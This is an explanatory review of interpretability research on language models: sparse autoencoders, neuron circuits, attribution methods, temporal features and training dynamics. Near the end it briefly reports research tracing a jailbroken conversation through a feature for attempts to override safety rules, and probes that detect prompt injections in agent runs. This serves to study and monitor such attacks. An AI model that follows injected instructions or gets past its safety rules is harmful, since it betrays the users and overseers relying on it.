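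Autoencoders can reconstruct a network's activity about equally well and still find different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activity nearly as well as the largest run, but only 2% of the features closely matched between the two. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

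*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the recorded texts, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Different runs might give the two features separate directions or merge them into one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the disagreement less worrying than it looks. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, numbers of features and matching rules.

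The features that almost never reappeared had little effect. These unstable features were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature removed in a comparison run. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable features also tended to be superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their AI-written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

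These measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they don't rule out an unstable feature that matters only in rare situations. A plausible description is also weak evidence, because other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions of features from networks with random weights.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features differed between runs but lay in much the same subspace. A subspace is a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Two autoencoders can learn features that lie in the same plane but point in different directions.

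We would expect this if some concepts need more than one dimension. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in order. Moving forward one day on such a circle is a turn of 360° / 7, or about 51°, and moving forward seven days leads back to the same day. A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the day.

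An autoencoder can still rebuild the circle by learning a separate feature for each day. A researcher reading the seven descriptions would learn that the model distinguishes the days, but not that it has arranged them in a circle. That arrangement might be the most useful thing to know about how the model calculates with them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Researchers understood only afterwards that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as angles.

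Curved features would also help explain why different runs produce different features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different autoencoders may cut the same curve into different straight pieces. If so, some features make sense only as a group, and researchers again have to work out which belong together.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

No list of a model's true features exists to check an autoencoder against, but researchers can test whether its features are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them as inputs to probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, using up to 128 features.

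They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the raw activations. Trying many autoencoders and quoting only the best result would have been unfair, so they imagined a researcher who tries all the methods on some spare examples, keeps the best one, and then tests it on new data. They asked whether this researcher would do better if the options included SAE probes.

With plenty of labelled data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help more in difficult conditions, where a few meaningful features might be more reliable than thousands of raw numbers. They found no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear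 probe in a direct comparison. On eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

An autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so it can't add information and may lose some through reconstruction error. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results for detecting harmful requests and announced that it would give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, the company still released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders and related tools.

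Defenders of the method reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. In the 2025 paper "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that a probe is the natural tool when researchers already have labels, while an autoencoder can point to something that nobody thought to label.

Of the three Base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it most and found that they contained ordinary text, while those for the other two features did not. Few people would have thought of training a probe to tell encoded text from other encoded data. *BehaviorBox* (2025) similarly uses an autoencoder to compare language models. Its input combines information about each word in context with the probabilities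 the models gave that word, and the resulting features identify specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

Discoveries should also be compared with what simpler methods find. Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading clues and wrong labels in their datasets using SAE features, but simple methods without an autoencoder found them about as well. Barez and colleagues report that in 2026 other researchers used independent component analysis, a much older technique that earlier studies may have implemented badly, and got results comparable to those of autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend methods that use labels when the concept is known in advance, and autoencoders for open-ended exploration.

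### Splitting the weights instead

An SAE describes the results of a calculation but not how the network performs it. A transcoder addresses this by using a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that the features approximate the layer's computation. Another variant, the crosscoder, learns one set of features for several layers, or for two models that researchers want to compare.

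Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at Goodfire, decompose the weights directly. A grid of weights, W, turns one list of numbers, x, into another. Their method writes it as a sum of simple parts:

W x ≈ Σ (v_c · x) × u_c

Each part c reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. Many different sets of parts add up to the same W, so the method needs a way to choose among them. A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each token. Training then weakens or removes the others, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that changes the model's output most. It adjusts the parts to keep that change as small as possible.

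This requirement discourages splitting. If the method replaced one real part with a hundred specialised copies and marked only one as needed, restoring some of the other ninety-nine would make the result far too large. In a test, the researchers allowed up to eight times as many parts, but the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used almost every available feature.

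The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They allowed up to 38,912 parts. By a looser count, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were needed for each token. With all the parts switched on, the model predicted text as well as if it had received 82% of its training. With only the needed parts switched on, the figure fell to 8–12%. This is close to the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, but that autoencoder replaced one layer, while this method replaced nearly the whole network. The two models are also hard to compare.

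The parts are not always simple either. In some runs, a part did two unrelated jobs, one when v_c · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, just as a neuron does. Removing supposedly unneeded parts also damaged the output when a program searched for the most harmful combination to remove. The damage was limited after 20 search steps, but after 160 the predictions no longer resembled the original model's.

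Current language models are far larger. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends weight decomposition to Qwen3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many weights. The method splits activations and weights together and ties each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. This leaves fewer possible ways to split the weights. But if a second run found different activation features, it might also split the weights differently.

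Researchers can also change the language model so that its activity is easier to split into features. Barez and colleagues describe a method from 2026 that trains a model further alongside an autoencoder and pushes the feature directions towards right angles. When the directions overlap little, only one combination of features fits each list of activations, and an autoencoder can find it much more reliably. The resulting features describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

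## How many neurons must be read together to explain one output?

To explain an output, researchers must find which parts of the network produced it and how those parts affected one another, whether the parts are neurons, autoencoder features or pieces of the weights. The result is called a circuit, and a person can follow it only if it is small.

A choice between two words makes a simple example. After "The parents", a language model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Subtracting one score from the other leaves a single number to explain:

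m = score of "are" − score of "is"

### Changing one neuron at a time

In an ablation, researchers replace a neuron's activation, run the rest of the network again, and take the change in m as the neuron's effect. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it may be an unusual value for that neuron. If the neuron's activation is near 2 on almost every text, setting it to zero creates a state that ordinary text rarely produces, and the output may get worse even if the neuron has nothing to do with grammar. Many researchers therefore use the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) or its activation on some other text. The choice affects the result, so ablation figures from different studies are often hard to compare.

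Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a matched text. The researcher runs the model on "The parent", saves the activations, and then runs it on "The parents" with one neuron's activation copied from the first run. Suppose m is 4 for the plural and −4 for the singular. If the copy lowers m from 4 to 3, the neuron accounts for 1 of the difference of 8. A neuron that helps with English in general has about the same activation on both texts, so copying it barely changes m. This makes the neurons that respond to singular and plural easier to identify. Matched pairs are easy to write for grammar but hard for a long conversation.

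Both methods need a separate run for every neuron. In GPT-2 XL, that is 307,200 runs for one prompt, or more than three million for a ten-token prompt if the researcher tests each position separately.

### One backward pass for all neurons

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly. Training programs already calculate gradients by working backwards from the output, and one such backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron at every position. Researchers then estimate each neuron's effect, called its attribution:

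attribution = (v − v′) × gradient

Here v is the neuron's activation on "The parents" and v′ is its activation on "The parent", or zero if there is no matched text. With v = 5.7, v′ = 1.7 and a gradient of 0.25, the attribution is (5.7 − 1.7) × 0.25 = 1, and computing it takes no separate run.

This is a first-order estimate. It assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way from v to v′ while the other neurons stay as they are. Three toy outputs show what can go wrong. Neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and v′ is 0:

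| Output | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Effect of removing A alone | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A × B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B, but never above 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For A + B, the two attributions add up to the effect of removing both neurons. For A × B, they add up to twice that effect, because neither neuron has an effect without the other and each gets credit for the whole output. In the third case, each neuron can make up for the loss of the other, and attribution misses them just as removing one neuron at a time does.

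Networks can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose neuron A normally produces the output alone, while neuron B, in a later layer, turns on only when A falls below 0.5 and then fully replaces it. A slight change in A changes the output, so A's attribution is 1. Yet removing A has no effect, because B takes over. The attribution is correct for the undisturbed run, but it does not predict the effect of removing A.

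Rescaling the residual stream before each layer has a similar effect. Suppose the neurons that push the output towards "are" add 8 to the stream in one direction, and everything else adds 6 at right angles to it. The total has a length of 10, so rescaling it to a length of 1 turns the 8 into 0.8. Removing neurons that supplied half of the 8 leaves 4 and 6, with a length of about 7.2. Rescaling now turns the 4 into 0.55, rather than the 0.4 that dividing by the old length would give, which makes up for part of the loss.

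*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small exploratory study of Gemma 2 2B posted on LessWrong, found that gradient attribution was good at picking out influential neurons but overestimated the effect of large changes, because of both the rescaling and the response of later layers.

Removing several neurons can also do far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin (2026) switched off neurons cumulatively, starting with the most important, and the models' predictions collapsed suddenly somewhere in the first 10 to 15. If removing these neurons ruins every prediction, the experiment does little to explain why the model chose "are".

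### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that explains this kind of choice in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They used four sentence patterns, including one like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" although "managers" is closer. For each pattern, they selected neurons using 300 matched pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 new pairs.

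They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept the highest, and set the rest to their averages. They then calculated two scores, in which m₀ is the value of m when every neuron is at its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m₀) / (m for the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit removed − m₀) / (m for the intact model − m₀)

If m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with every neuron at its average, and 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If removing the circuit lowers m to 1.4, completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1. A low completeness score is good, despite the name, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If neurons outside the circuit can take over its role, m stays high after the circuit is removed, which raises the completeness score.

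Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between v′ and v. This helps when the effect of a neuron levels off. Suppose v′ = 0 and m rises one-for-one with v until v reaches 1, then stays flat. At v = 2 the gradient is zero, so the simple method finds no effect. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives the correct effect, 0.5 × 2 = 1. The method needed ten backward passes. With it, circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

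A method called RelP closed the gap with a single backward pass. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on that text, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. The halving helps with the SwiGLU neuron that has a gate sum of 3, an input sum of 2 and an activation of about 5.7. Ordinary gradients assign about 6.5 to the gate sum and 5.7 to the input sum, which add up to more than twice the activation. RelP assigns about 2.86 to each, which add up to the activation. The total credit also stays the same from layer to layer on the way back through the network.

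With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, fewer than one in 2,000, brought both scores close to perfect. SAE features gave circuits of about the same size, but an autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error that researchers have to include in the circuit or ignore. Neurons have no such error because they are parts of the model itself.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse. According to Arora and colleagues, those comparisons used the summed output of each MLP layer instead of the individual neurons inside it. Circuits built from the summed output were about 100 times as large. As with the rotated pentagon, there is no reason for each number in the summed output to match a single feature.

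The 200 neurons only partly explain the verb. The test left the attention layers running, and attention has to carry information from "athlete" to the position where the model predicts the verb. The sentences also follow fixed patterns, and m compares only two words. Explaining why the model ranked thousands of other words as it did would take more neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows the weighted connections between the input tokens, the important neurons and the possible outputs.

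Researchers get the weights by applying the same calculation to pairs of neurons. Suppose an earlier neuron accounts for 2 of a later neuron's activation of 5, or 40%. If the later neuron contributes 1.5 to the output's score, then 40% of that, or 0.6, flows through the connection. The calculation can include or block routes through other neurons, and blocking them gave Arora and colleagues more accurate graphs.

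Arora and colleagues drew such graphs for 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had traced how a Claude model answered this question, using learned features instead of neurons. They found that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the same steps would appear in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

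They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons met this threshold. An AI model had already written descriptions of the neurons, and they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched those in the Claude study.

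They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This neuron's effect comes from its negative activations.

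The experiment is good evidence that the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, because intervening on that step changes the answer as expected. But the six-part description of the computation is incomplete. It covers only 23 of 257 neurons, which the researchers chose because their descriptions made sense. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

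Tracing the connections between neurons makes the problem worse. For the verb task, the analysis started from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, which can form about 500,000 pairs. Reaching 80% faithfulness required keeping about 100,000 connections.

### Grouping neurons automatically

If many neurons do the same job, a reader can treat them as one. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that groups these neurons and describes each group without a person choosing the neurons.

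ADAG gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. The words around the point where a neuron fires, which researchers usually examine, often don't include the cause. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted word was at an earlier position in the text than the one where the model made the prediction.

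The program then compares the profiles of every pair of neurons. If a is the similarity of their input profiles and b is the similarity of their output profiles, with negative values counted as zero, then:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 get a similarity of 0.18, though the ordinary average of a and b is 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore rarely end up in the same group. When the program formed 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within them had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

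One AI model writes several descriptions of each group, another tries to predict the profile from each description, and ADAG keeps the description with the most accurate predictions. On the hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the AI-written descriptions of inputs scored 0.774 on average and an expert's scored 0.779, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For outputs, the AI scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The AI had an advantage in this comparison because ADAG kept the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

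The researchers sorted the neurons for all the capital questions into 64 groups and switched off one group at a time. On the Dallas question, they got these results:

| Group switched off | Likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "not southern capitals" | Austin 98.4% |

These changes fit the descriptions. Removing most of the other groups made little difference, either because they contribute little or because others can replace them. Removing two groups at once would help to tell these cases apart, and grouping makes this practical because 64 groups form only 2,016 pairs, while the neurons form billions. However, the researchers chose the number of groups, and a group that works as a unit on questions about capitals may not do so on other text. The researchers also used ADAG to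 find groups of neurons that affect whether the model gives harmful advice.

### How many activations ordinary text requires

A question about Texas uses only part of what a model can do. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neuron activations Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs to predict ordinary text. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which blocks of neurons, or experts, run for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

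The loss is the average of −ln(p) over tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the loss starts at 2, a 2.9% increase raises it to 2.058. The typical probability of the right token then falls from about 13.5% to 12.8%, so the model still works well. But the damage could be concentrated on a small share of tokens. The average loss would also rise by 2.9% if the loss rose by 29% on a tenth of the tokens and stayed the same on the others, provided that tenth started with an average loss.

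The 7.8% of neurons that remain are a different set at each token. A researcher explaining one prediction can ignore most of the activations in that row of the recording. But they could not permanently delete the other 92.2% of the neurons, because most of them will be among the strongest on some other text.

Tigges and colleagues next examined how many different functions each neuron has. Across many texts, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped texts where the neuron has similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that affected the model's behavior far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

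Modes address part of the argument over what counts as one concept. A neuron has one mode if it receives the same inputs and affects the same later neurons in every text it responds to, even if a person would see those texts as unrelated.

### What the description tests measure

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways, each with its own baseline.

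A second AI model read a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. For the Colorado neuron, even the vaguer description "places in the western United States" would pass most of the time, because few random passages mention such places. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would better test whether the description is precise.

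For the second test, an AI model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token, in the range where the neuron fires strongly. These simulated values repaired 73% of the restorable part of the damage caused by removing the neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and 0.008 of that was restorable, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.006. This test is more demanding than the first because the simulation has to match the strength of the activity as well as its presence. It does not cover weak activations, which matter less individually but are far more numerous.

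Finally, AI models used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that leads to such text must have captured something that drives the neuron. It could still leave out a second kind of text that activates the neuron, since text about Colorado alone would be enough to produce that stronger firing.

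OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but it used a different test from these, so the results can't be compared directly to measure progress.

### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues got their 92.2% figure from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many of the strongest activations each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

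In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense families showed the same pattern:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
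| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone who wants to understand a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Reading one neuron per second without a break would take about four hours for one token of the smallest Gemma model and more than three days for one token of the largest.

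The comparison somewhat disadvantages large models. They predict text better, so their loss is already lower and a 2.9% margin is smaller in absolute terms. A large model might need far fewer neurons if it only had to match a small model's predictions. The method also ranks neurons by how strongly they activate, not by how much they affect the output, so a better ranking might reduce the number needed for models of every size.

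inneratom-ai also criticizes Tigges and colleagues for leaving the shared expert, which runs for every token, out of their count. At each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8%, but they also kept the whole shared expert. With it included, inneratom-ai calculated that they had kept about 18% of the active neurons. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is still sparser than any of the Gemma models by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggested.

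Mixtures of experts may also be unusually easy to interpret. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared them with dense models in *The Expert Strikes Back*, using probes limited to a few neurons. Neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts.

Part of that difference could come from the router. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in numbers, regardless of the neuron's weights. inneratom-ai checked this in two models by grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. inneratom-ai has not yet applied this check to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the explanation may not hold there. It also plans to test Cammarata's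 estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

The results for verbs and for ordinary text are compatible because they concern different things. About 200 neurons can account for a preference between "is" and "are" in a fixed type of sentence, but preserving nearly all of a model's predictions takes tens or hundreds of thousands of activations per token in the dense models.

### Linking neurons into circuits

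In the debate over Cammarata's essay, Hilton objected that interpretable neurons are not enough, because researchers still have to link them into circuits. Evidence from circuit tracing supports this objection. Even for the choice of a verb, the connections far outnumbered the neurons. A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs.

Cammarata expects the links between neurons to help. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares interpreting a network to solving a crossword, in which each answer limits what the others can be. A proposed meaning for one neuron has to fit the neurons that feed into it and those that use its output, so mistakes should become easier to spot as more neurons are explained. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague such as deception. The Dallas circuit offers modest support, since the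 meanings of its groups fit together, but nobody has yet mapped a large model in this way.

Nanda's example in the Hindustan Times, of neurons for pointed objects and socks that are dangerous only together, is harder to address with more mapping. Suppose the dangerous output is A × B, where A and B are the two neurons' activations. Each neuron's attribution is then also A × B, so both attributions are zero on any text where either neuron is inactive. An attribution graph for such a text will correctly omit the combination, because it did not contribute to the output. The sock neuron's gradient is above zero whenever the pointed-object neuron is active, so a search that included inactive neurons could in principle find the link, although a threshold in a later layer could hide that gradient too.

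Cammarata admits that the question is open. He suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need, but calls this idea "highly speculative".

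## What does recording over time add?

A circuit explains one output of one finished model, but not how a long conversation led up to that output or how training produced the circuit. Researchers study the effect of the conversation by comparing activity across many tokens, and the effect of training by recording the same network at several points during training.

### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

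A thousand consecutive tokens contain far less independent evidence than a thousand tokens from different texts, because a topic or a speaker usually lasts for many tokens. Suppose a feature's strength has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and 0.81 between tokens two apart, falling by the same factor with each further token. An estimate of its average from n consecutive tokens is then about as reliable as one from n × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) independent tokens, so 1,000 consecutive tokens are equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

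In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model's activations at one token overlap with those at earlier tokens. Weighted sums of the activations at the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would account for only about 22%. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew as the text went on.

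Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder ignores token order, because it adds up a separate error for each token and shuffling the tokens would not change the total. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming features at different positions are independent. The autoencoder does receive context, because attention has brought earlier information into each token's activations, but nothing in its training favours one lasting feature for "this story is set at sea" over a series of brief ones.

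### Separating context from new information

Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activations at token t into two parts:

x_t = p_t + n_t

A small attention layer computes the predictable part, p_t, by combining information from earlier tokens. The remainder, n_t, is what the current token adds. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes n_t, which is the only part that has to be sparse.

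The method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders did, but p_t contained structure that their features missed. In 50 synthetic stories, p_t was similar for tokens within the same event and different for tokens in separate events. Ordinary features mainly grouped tokens by word, so they were similar for every "and" regardless of its place in the story. In the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the links between words in p_t matched the correct reading, while those in ordinary features matched the misleading one.

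The researchers also gave the model a random walk through a made-up map of linked words. The model inferred from the text alone which words were neighbours, and p_t reproduced the map. For four of the nine words, replacing p_t with its value for another word changed the model's predictions as the map implied. Ordinary features did not allow such edits, but success on four of nine words is only partial evidence that p_t captures what the model uses. The method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where n_t accounted for most of the reconstruction.

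### Features that last for many tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual list of features but reserves 20% of it for lasting ones. Training pushes the values of these features to be similar at adjacent tokens and different across texts. Without the second condition, features that never changed would meet the first.

When the researchers joined passages on different subjects, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*, the most active features changed near the joins. Smoothness within a passage is weak evidence, since training rewarded it. Probes identified the subject of a question better from these autoencoders than from ordinary ones, which is more convincing because training had used no subject labels. The features also revealed a flaw in an Anthropic dataset of human preferences about harmless replies. Rejected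 replies tended to be longer, so a model could learn to favor short replies instead of harmless ones.

The 20% share is a choice made in advance. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let each feature learn how long it lasts:

h_t = λ × h_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × a_t

Here a_t is the feature's strength at the current token, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from h_t. If λ is 0, h_t depends only on the current token. If λ is 0.9, an old signal halves in about 7 tokens, and at the maximum λ of 0.999, it halves in about 690 tokens.

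Most features learned a low λ. The few slow ones, with a high λ, followed the subject of the text, and features chosen by their λ predicted the subject nearly as well as features chosen with subject labels. In a control experiment on ordinary autoencoders, the signal along a feature's direction faded faster when the researchers strung together sentences from unrelated documents, which suggests that the persistence comes from the documents themselves. But slow features are harder to describe. On Gemma 2 2B, AI-written descriptions scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones, perhaps because the test relies on a feature's response to particular tokens.

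### Long reasoning and agent runs

Recordings are much longer when a model reasons at length or works as an agent. Suppose an autoencoder with 128 active features per token is applied at four layers. A conversation of 250 tokens would give 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 active features, and an agent run of 100,000 tokens would give about 51 million. Attention could also connect about 5 billion pairs of tokens in the agent run.

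In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduced the number of active features by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation. If the 250 tokens form ten turns, the number falls to 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120.

The researchers applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The attribution graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections, which a program cut to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections. The researchers then manually traced a chain from safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through a feature for attempts to override safety rules, to the repetition. Tracing with per-token features led to chemical names and a data format, which did not explain the repetition.

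Averaging also loses detail. An AI judge that saw only descriptions of a turn's active features picked the right text from ten candidates 95% of the time with per-token features and 74% of the time with averaged ones. But when asked which list described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the averaged list to the same per-token list in 80% of comparisons.

Features that seem to represent reasoning may only detect certain words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that between 30% and 78% of the features it examined, depending on the model, layer and dataset, owed more than half their activity to 30 tokens. A feature for "wait" will fire on "Please wait by the entrance" and miss a change of plan that doesn't use the word. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on averages over passages of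 32 to 512 tokens. With such cue words removed, these features still detected 66% of the cases of backtracking, compared with under 5% for token-level features.

An agent's action can have a cause hundreds of tokens earlier, such as a malicious instruction in a web page, called a prompt injection. Luo and colleagues replayed agent runs through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text, and tested it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features gave the clearer signal at first, but it fell towards chance, while slow features retained more of theirs. Because the runs came from another model, they could not show that such features affected the agent's actions.

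### A sudden change during training

To study training, researchers run the same texts through copies of the network saved at intervals, called checkpoints.

The best-known finding from checkpoints is about attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each move information separately. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, the head makes "Okafor" more likely.

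Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a short window of training, just as the model gets much better at using earlier text. No scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing, and small models developed the heads in the same way on different data. After this window, the models were worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as one would expect if they had started copying.

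*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump in a small two-layer transformer. At each checkpoint, the researchers cut the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output. In the finished model, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same heads had helped reduce the loss. Someone who examined only the finished model would not know it had earlier relied on another method.

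### Steady progress before a jump

In grokking, a network soon gets its training examples right but fails on new ones for a long time before its test accuracy suddenly rises. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in small transformers that add numbers as on a clock, by treating them as angles.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is a rotation of 270° and 5 is a rotation of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Once the researchers knew that the networks added in this way, they could measure how far the rotation method had developed at each checkpoint. They found three gradual phases. The network first memorised the examples, then built the rotation circuit while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped in the last phase, as the network removed the memorised answers.

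Barez and colleagues summarise a later explanation based on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Memorising and rotating can both give the right answers on the training examples, but weight decay favours the circuit that produces them more efficiently. This explanation is somewhat more credible because it correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

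### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

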